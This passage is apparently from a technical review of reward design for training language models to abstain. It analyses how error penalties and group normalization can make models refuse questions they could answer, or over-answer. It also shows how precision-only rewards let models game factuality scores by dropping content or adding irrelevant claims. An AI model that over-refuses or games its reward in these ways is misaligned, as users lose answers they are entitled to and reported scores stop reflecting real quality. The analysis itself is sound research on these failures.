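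Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one false answer. With a two-valued reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both get −1. The average is −1, so both advantages are 0 and training does not favour the abstention. With the three-valued reward, the abstention gets 0 and the false answer gets −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the false answer has an advantage of −1.

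Right answers raise the group's average and so count against abstaining. The table gives the advantage of the abstention in several groups.

| Group | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 1 wrong | 0 | +1 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | −1 | −0.30 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | −0.38 | +0.90 |

With the two-valued reward, an abstention can never score above the group's average. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that with the three-valued reward, this average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the same 0.5 threshold as before.

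Wei and colleagues say that any group with both a right answer and an abstention discourages abstaining. The last row is an exception, but their description held on average. During training, abstentions became rarer in groups with both and more common in groups with only errors and abstentions.

### Changing only the reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. The training set has only 656 questions, according to Pan and colleagues, who reused it. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents, and a larger model judged the answers.

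Training the same models with the two-valued reward isolates the effect of scoring abstention separately. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Prompting only: right / wrong | Two-valued: right / wrong | Three-valued: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
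| Llama, no retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, no retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers in all four rows and almost eliminated abstention. With retrieval, Llama gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions under the three-valued reward than under the two-valued one. The three-valued reward is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 points. In the other rows, this break-even penalty is between 0.13 and 0.29.

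TruthRL's abstentions were far from random. If the Llama model trained with the two-valued reward had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as the TruthRL model, it would have been right on 33.0% of all questions and wrong on 30.2%. Without retrieval, Llama gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones after TruthRL than after R-Tuning.

The loss in accuracy varied between question sets. With retrieval, Llama answered 56.6% of CRAG questions correctly instead of 60.3%. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, it answered 15.0% correctly instead of 26.1%, but it also answered 15.9% incorrectly instead of 73.7%.

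Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL teaches a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with a two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them. But a model that refused everything would do even better on these questions, so comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?" are a more informative test. On those, TruthRL raised right answers from 49.5% with prompting alone to 68.9% and lowered wrong ones from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from better answers, though the test probably had only 103 questions, judging by the percentages.

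The benefit was smaller for a more capable model. On average over the four sets, TruthRL reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% and barely changed its accuracy (50.7% before and 50.9% after).

### Labels and checkers

Wei and colleagues also tried combining the three-valued reward with fixed labels for questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. On those questions, only an abstention earned the point. Llama's average accuracy with retrieval fell from 44.4% to 42.1%, and its errors did not decrease. Wei and colleagues suspect the labels became outdated as the model learned, the same dynamic conflict Zhu and colleagues described in supervised fine-tuning.

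The three-valued reward also depends on a checker that recognizes right answers. If the checker accepts only a fraction s of them, an answer with probability q of being right earns 2sq − 1 points on average, so answering pays only when

q > 1 / (2s).

With s = 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. If s is 0.5 or less, answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with simple rules, Llama abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. The rules probably rejected right answers that were worded differently from the reference.

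### Raising and lowering the reward for abstaining

As with I-CALM's payoffs, an abstention reward of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of r and tested it on CRAG with retrieval. The share of right answers is calculated from the other two.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
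| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 avoided about seven wrong answers for each right one lost. Raising it to 0.5 avoided only 3.6 more wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 6.1 more right ones. Chow proved that under the optimum rule, too, this trade-off worsens as abstention increases.

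Even the negative reward doubled abstention from the prompted model's 7.7%, perhaps partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, raising r widens the gap between their rewards but increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the abstentions' advantage is the same for all three values of r. The same cancellation happens in groups of only right answers and abstentions. r therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

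In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) calculate that the division would also shift the threshold in one of their tasks, and they train without the division.

### Whether "truthfulness" settles the trade-off

Wei and colleagues define "truthfulness" as accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The three runs above scored 30.8, 37.2 and 34.7, so Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 gives the best balance. But this score sets λ to 1, the same penalty that the reward of 0 imposes. At λ = 3, the run with a reward of 0.5 is best, scoring 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6 and −23.0 for the others. The reward of 0 is best when λ is between about 0.15 and 1.7. The truthfulness scores therefore don't show that 1 is the right penalty.

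TruthRL's advantage over most other methods does not depend on that choice. Wei and colleagues rescored the CRAG results with abstention weights equivalent to λ = 1/3 and λ = 3, and TruthRL still beat prompting, plain fine-tuning and R-Tuning. They left out the two-valued model, which would rank above TruthRL on CRAG only if λ were below about 0.18.

A fixed threshold allows the chance of being right to differ between questions, although Pan and colleagues object that it treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method uses an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. The expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is still the better choice when p is below 0.5. The threshold therefore stays the same, and only the strength of the incentive changes. In single training runs, their method beat the fixed reward on 17 of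 31 datasets.

Zhang and colleagues, who distinguish answering ability from distinguishing ability, reimplemented TruthRL with an adjustable abstention reward, which allows comparisons at matched coverage.

### Answers the model never learns

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, repeated the comparison with the same two models but trained them on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. The table gives results on that set without retrieval. (Their two-valued reward gave 0 rather than −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention, which makes no difference to GRPO's advantages.)

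| Method | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Two-valued | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

Here, the three-valued reward avoided only about 1.5 wrong answers for each right answer Llama lost, compared with nearly four in Wei and colleagues' averages with retrieval. Qwen abstained on 83.0% of the questions.

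The model may never have learned some of the missing right answers, rather than withholding them. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, the most common groups affecting abstention were those with only errors and abstentions. These groups always push the model towards abstaining, so it may stop attempting questions before it learns to answer them. *UCPO* (2026) describes a similar imbalance on difficult tasks.

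KARL, Gao and colleagues' own method, is meant to preserve those attempts. If any answer in the group is right, an abstention is penalized as much as an error; if none is right, an abstention gets the full point. In the first stage, half of the training data uses the two-valued reward instead. Models trained with KARL gave more right answers than those trained with the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. At λ = 1, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 versus 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 versus 6.8). Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both models because their reliability score weighs abstention differently.

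When the first stage used only the two-valued reward, Llama stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not bring abstention back because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov's results show why continued attempts matter. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a penalty of about 2.9 for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile only when accuracy is above 0.75. The model's accuracy on the problems it answered began at 0.70 but passed 0.75 within 40 training steps. After 100 steps, it still answered 94% of the test problems. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how larger penalties can make a model stop answering entirely.

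### Medical and mathematics questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward for two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the four-option medical entrance exam questions in MedMCQA. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
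|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so on average it earns as much as abstaining. On CRAG, where most questions offer no options to guess from, 15.4% of responses were still abstentions under the same reward.

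The best reward also depended on the model's accuracy. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%. A model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by answering everything when its accuracy was above the threshold and nothing when it was below. Granite came close to this, abstaining on 78% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and on all of them at 0.65.

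Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without severe loss of accuracy. But with a reward of −0.25, Qwen gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than before training. At 0, it gave 9.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions than before training and almost as many wrong ones. Only the reward of 0.3 clearly reduced its errors, by 17.0 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 17.4 points.

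On MATH, where answers are open-ended, Granite almost never produced "I don't know", so training had few abstentions to reinforce. Training with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 66.0%, but the trained model never abstained.

To introduce abstention, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5. The resulting model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. By their account, this halved the untrained model's errors and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. But compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

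## How an error penalty can train a model to refuse everything

At a threshold of 0.65, refusing every question may have been Granite's best option. But training with an error penalty can make a model refuse even questions it would answer correctly 95% of the time. Che, Yuan and colleagues explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Chow's rule gives the best policy for an agent that knows its chances of being right and can adopt any policy. A language model instead learns its policy through gradient steps, small changes to its parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that these steps can lead to refusing every question even when the best policy is to answer some of them.

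### Two forces that fade together

Suppose a model first decides whether to answer, and let v be its internal score for answering. The probability that it answers is

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v),

which is 0.88 at v = 2, 0.5 at v = 0 and 0.007 at v = −5. If the answer has probability q of being right, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average. The expected score for the question is then σ(v) × m.

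A gradient step changes v in proportion to the slope of this expected score, which is σ′(v) × m. The factor σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) measures how much the answer probability responds to a small change in v. It is 0.25 at v = 0 but only 0.00005 at v = −10. So when a model almost never answers, the reward for answering barely changes v.

The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, might be expected to prevent this. If the model started at v₀ and the penalty has strength β, the total push on v is

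σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The pull back towards v₀ contains the same factor σ′(v), so it shrinks along with the reward gradient. If v has fallen from v₀ = 2 to −10 and β = 0.01, the pull is about 0.000005, whereas it would be 0.12 without this factor.

The KL penalty for refusing everything is also limited. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the KL divergence of complete refusal is about 2.1, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is only about 0.02 points per question. If the starting model loses more than that on average, refusing everything scores higher than not changing. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which standard preference training does not do, would help because the penalty would then grow without limit as refusal becomes certain.

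### Why hard questions silence easy ones

Shrinking gradients alone do not push a model the wrong way. If every question had its own independent v, the factor σ′(v) would slow training, but each v would still eventually settle at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, that value is far above zero where answering is the better choice and far below zero where it is not, much as Chow's rule prescribes.

The collapse needs three conditions, and in the simplified model removing any one of them prevents it:

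1. Answering everything loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
2. The questions share a bounded readout. The model computes v for all of them from the same few parameters, using a signal that can vary only within a fixed range.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

With an error penalty of λ = 4.5, a model that gets hard questions right 25% of the time loses about 3.1 points on average for each one it answers. If it gets easy questions right 95% of the time, it gains about 0.7 points on average for each of those. On a set of 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones, answering everything would lose 250 points on the hard questions and gain 14.5 on the easy ones. If the model starts out answering nearly everything, the push to lower the shared part of v is about 17 times as strong as the push to raise it, so the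 model becomes less likely to answer the easy questions too.

Answering the easy questions would still earn more reward after that, but σ′(v) is now so small that the reward barely changes the model. To recover, the model has to amplify the signal that separates easy questions from hard ones. Because this signal is bounded, the gap between the two groups grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time. The model can eventually recover, but the time this takes increases exponentially with the gap it needs.

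Meanwhile, the average reward in this example rises from about −2.36 points per question to 0 as the model learns to refuse everything. The best possible policy, answering only the easy questions, would earn 0.145, so complete refusal achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward curve therefore rises quickly and levels off, as it often does in successful training, and a developer would need to track coverage to notice the problem.

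Simulations support the claim that these conditions matter. In one, half the questions had a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half had 0.2, and the model had a strong but bounded signal of which type each question was. With an error penalty of λ = 4.5, the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model answered none. At λ = 1, the model did not collapse into refusing everything, because the average accuracy of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.5. Replacing the bounded signal with an unbounded one let the model stop refusing everything and reach the best policy.

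### Refusal within ten training steps

Che and colleagues then trained whole language models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, on trivia and little-known facts. In the training mix, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The researchers set λ to 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering.

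They tracked the model's probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training. To check whether the model could still answer these questions, they also forced it to answer each one 256 times. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The table gives the median probability of answering.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
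| 1.5B, error penalty (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | at most 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, error penalty (one run) | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 1.5B model retained its knowledge. When forced to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the researchers could be confident that its accuracy stayed above the 0.82 threshold at every check, so almost every refusal of those questions was an over-refusal.

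By the end of training, the gradient from the reward was exactly 0 on a fixed set of test questions, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. The reward gradient can reach exactly 0 because a group of only refusals has no differences to compare. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only refusals.

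The control is good evidence that the reward from the hard questions caused the collapse. It does not show that a bounded readout spread the effect to the easy questions, since any parameters shared by the two kinds of question could have spread it.

The 7B model was more cautious from the start. When allowed to abstain, it answered about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, ending with a median of 1.0 but an average of only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many of the easy questions. This matches the prediction of a late escape, though we can't tell from a single run how typical the timing is. Many training runs would have ended long before then, such as that of Pan and colleagues, who trained for 20 steps.

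Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar spillover in a different task, in which two models judged whether programs were correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When trying to find a bug in a faulty program earned three times as much on average as answering "correct", the models recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. Calling those programs buggy could never earn a reward, so the habit must have spread from the faulty ones. Training did not cause this problem when the ratio was two.

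### How group normalization erases the penalty

GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, but the runs above did not. That division can cause the opposite error, training a model to answer when it should abstain.

Suppose a group has eight attempts, of which seven are refusals and one is an answer with reward r. The average reward is r/8, and the standard deviation is √7 × |r|/8. The answer's advantage is therefore

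(r − r/8) ÷ (√7 × |r|/8) = ±√7,

or about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out, so it makes no difference whether a wrong answer costs 1 point or 100. The average push towards answering is proportional to

q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7,

which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. Once answers have become rare, the model is effectively training with an error penalty of 1.

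At λ = 4.5, the developer wants the model to abstain unless q is above 0.82. But when the model seldom answers a question with q between 0.50 and 0.82, normalization pushes it to answer more. Once it answers more often, groups contain several answers, so the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes it back toward abstaining. If each question has its own v, the answer rate settles where the two effects balance, and this rate is lower for larger groups. In groups of eight, it is about 20% for a question with q = 0.6 and about 70% for one with q = 0.7, whereas under Chow's rule the model would answer neither.

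While the model still answers often, normalization leaves the threshold roughly where it should be but limits the effect of a harsher penalty. In one calculation, raising λ from 1 to 200 only about doubled the push towards refusal.

Some developers discard groups in which every attempt has the same score and sample replacements. Che and colleagues prove that doing so does not slow the collapse for a given number of attempts. Each training step has a larger effect but requires more attempts, and the two changes cancel out.

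They tested these predictions by training just four parameters on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, the push was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. They did not train a whole language model with normalization at a high penalty, so it is still unknown how much over-answering this causes in practice.

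*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a related distortion in models that forecast events and are rewarded for the accuracy of their stated probabilities. Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With it, the forecasts became too extreme and their probability scores got worse, but the model picked the right outcome about as often.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL succeeded with an error penalty, even though such a penalty can make a model refuse everything within ten training steps. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL and Pan and colleagues' method both use λ = 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5, so normalization does not move it. Collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, which may not have been true of their training data, especially with retrieved documents. For example, on CRAG with retrieval, Llama got most questions right after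 training with the two-valued reward, so by that stage answering everything would have earned points.

The replication by Gao and colleagues without retrieval is consistent with this explanation. Qwen got fewer than half of the questions right even after training for accuracy, and it abstained much more under the three-valued reward than Llama, which got more than half right. This does not prove that the same mechanism was at work, because many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

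Some evidence suggests that the first condition is common. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models had a net score above zero, so most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Che and colleagues calculate that training such a model on those questions with λ = 1 would at first push it towards refusing. The calculation assumes that the model refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff. It is also dated, since the best models now have net scores of around 50. Developers also would not normally train on questions this hard.

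The experiments also used only one model family and short factual questions, in mixtures chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The models had to choose between answering and refusing in the first token, whereas a model can word an ordinary refusal in many ways and may reach it only after reasoning. The proof for models that write full replies assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. This isn't true of ordinary language models, although the ones in the experiments still collapsed into refusing everything.

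Bottman and Oblomkov provide some evidence without the forced choice. In their GSM8K experiment, when the reward for "I don't know" was too high relative to the reward for a right answer, the model ended up attempting at most 20% of the test problems.

### Answer rates that barely respond to the reward

A milder problem is that changing the reward may not change how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 0.25 to 0.75. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Llama answered 91.7% of TriviaQA questions with the lowest abstention reward and 92.4% with the highest, although a higher reward should have made it answer less often.

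Most of these models still answered a large share of the questions, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Normalization probably explains part of this, because the abstention reward cancels out in any group that does not contain all three outcomes. The same change in reward had a larger effect in Wei and colleagues' own tests on CRAG.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for replying "uncertain". When that reward was 0.5 or 0.8, Llama 3.1 8B learned to reply "uncertain" to every mathematics problem in training. Qwen3-8B, which already solved most of the problems, almost never gave that reply.

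They attribute both outcomes to biased advantages, but the second is partly the optimal response to the payoffs. In their formula, an "uncertain" reply has a negative advantage exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct exceeds the reward for uncertainty. This is Chow's rule again, so a model whose accuracy on attempted answers is above that threshold should stop abstaining.

Their account of the first outcome is more convincing. When right answers are scarce, the combined push towards "uncertain" is roughly √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of attempts in which the model already answers "uncertain". The push grows from 0.3 at u = 0.1 to 0.5 at u = 0.5, so it strengthens as uncertain replies become more common, until they make up half of the total.

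*UCPO* replaces the fixed reward with one that reverses when abstention becomes common. It first calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting the uncertain replies. Each uncertain reply then gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − u) × w/(u + w) − u × r/(r + w),

where r, w and u are now the shares of right, wrong and uncertain replies in the group. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one uncertain reply, γ is 0.73, which encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five uncertain, it is −0.35, which discourages it.

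The table shows the effect for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The shares are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 16.4% | 12.1% | 71.5% |
| UCPO | 45.3% | 29.0% | 25.7% |

UCPO avoided nearly half of the wrong answers and lost almost no right ones. The trade-off was worse on the multiple-choice set MMLU-Redux2. Compared with training on right-or-wrong rewards, Llama gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also 11 fewer right ones.

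The formula prevents the model from always answering or always abstaining, even when that would be best. When γ is zero, the formula stops pushing the model toward answering or abstaining. This happens at an abstention rate of 22% if 90% of the attempted answers to a question are right, and at 72% if only 10% are right. The method therefore encourages some needless refusals on easy questions and some false answers on hard ones. In practice it smooths and rescales γ, so these rates are only a guide.

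The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows this pattern. After UCPO training, Qwen3-8B answered 41% of PopQA questions and 46% of TriviaQA questions, even though 72% of its answers were wrong on the first set and only 11% on the second. After TruthRL training, the same model answered 20% and 78%, which fits the difference in difficulty much better. Averaged over nine settings, the risk with UCPO was 32.0%. Withholding the original model's answers that varied most between samples gave a risk of 24.6% at the same coverage.

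Pan and colleagues make a smaller change in *TIAR*. Their abstention reward also depends on how many attempted answers are right, but they add it to the advantage after normalization. An earlier version added it to the reward itself, which raised the group's average on hard questions and so weakened the signal from the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. Adding it after normalization avoids this and also prevents the division from cancelling it.

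The benefit is hard to judge from single training runs. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength lowered accuracy on one set of questions about recent facts from 54% to 37%, but accuracy was 56% at half strength and 55% at full strength. Because the drop appeared only at the weakest setting, it could easily be noise.

Neither method can get the model to answer a question again once every attempt in the group is a refusal. *UCPO* discards such groups, and TIAR makes no adjustment when there are no attempted answers to count. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that changing the advantages can fully solve the problem. Che and colleagues propose requiring an answer and a confidence score for every question in training, and deciding only afterwards which answers to withhold.

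## Training for factual long answers can strip out content

Training a model against false claims can remove useful content from long answers without causing any refusals. On a short question, the model either answers or abstains, but a biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and the model can leave out any of them while still seeming to answer.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

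The usual way to check a long answer comes from *FActScore* (2023). It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two.
2. A search finds passages about each claim in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.

The score, called factual precision, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. It doesn't measure how much the answer leaves out. Suppose one answer makes three safe claims, all true, and another makes twenty, of which eighteen are true. The first scores 100% and the second 90%, although the second contains fifteen more true claims. If each true claim added 1 point and each false one subtracted λ points, the longer answer would score higher for any λ below 7.5.

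Adding a claim raises precision on average only if the claim's chance of being true exceeds the precision of the answer so far. This threshold depends on what the model has already written, not on how much an error matters. If an answer contains three claims that are certain to be true, its precision is 100%, so adding a fourth that is 99% likely to be true lowers the expected score. *FActScore* warns that a model may score higher by stating fewer facts or abstaining too often, since refusals are left out of the average.

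### Rewarding precision alone

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore, a later version of this method that checks claims by web search. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

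They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that could have up to three parts:

F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × J

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 if not. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The results below are averages over six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

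| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

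Chen, Kulikov and colleagues write that optimizing for factuality alone can produce much shorter answers, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose. The win rate was probably lower because some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

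The 1 in the denominator, included to avoid dividing by zero, may have helped keep the answers long. With it, an answer with three claims, all true, scores only 0.75, while an answer with eighteen true claims out of twenty scores 0.86.

Adding a reward for detail produced more supported claims but made the answers even less relevant. Replacing it with a reward for relevance raised the win rate above 50% and kept most of the gain in precision. When the reward included all three parts, giving detail more weight brought the irrelevant material back. All of these scores come from automatic graders, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive.

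### All-or-nothing credit

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They told the checker that "omitting information is not a factual error".

In principle, this reward favors short answers more strongly than a precision reward does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a three-claim answer earns the point 86% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36% of the time. "I don't know" always earns the point, so a model could get the maximum reward by never answering. TruthRL's three-valued reward, by contrast, scores an abstention below a right answer.

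The KL penalty works against this loss of content, because in the ideal RLHF solution described earlier, two replies with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Training would then remove false answers and leave the balance between right answers and abstentions unchanged. A real model can only approximate this, because it cannot always distinguish its false answers from its true ones.

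The approximation was fairly good for Qwen3-8B on short questions. The table shows results before and after training. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, were calculated from the published figures.

| Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
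| GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms on both sets. If the model had withheld the same number of PopQA answers at random, its overall accuracy there would have been only 10%. When told to make its best guess, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the right answers it withheld.

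Long answers became shorter but hardly less informative. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the win rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.9%. Training with VeriScore as the reward instead lowered it to 42.2%, and that model tended to write irrelevant or trivially true statements. This comparison does not include the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary.

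The good result also depended on limits outside the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a KL penalty of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and that tripling it prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

### Training on short and long answers together

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar all-or-nothing reward for long answers, but replaced the KL penalty with a deduction of up to 0.2 points for answers with little detail. This deduction is probably too small to make long answers worthwhile. In the example where each claim is 95% likely to be correct, the three-claim answer would still earn 0.66 points on average after the full deduction, compared with 0.36 for the twenty-claim answer.

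The same training run included short questions, on which a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. After training, Qwen3-4B's right answers on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. Some of the training questions came from TriviaQA, which may have helped.

The results for long answers were less even. Multiplying the published number of claims per answer by the share that were correct gives these averages for Qwen3-4B:

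| Test | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (questions on many topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

In biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training removed false claims and added some correct ones. On the other two tests, more than four fifths of the claims were already correct, and the model lost about three correct claims for each wrong one it avoided. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, which we can't tell from a simple count. But the loss fits Chow's result that each further reduction in errors requires giving up more correct answers than the last.

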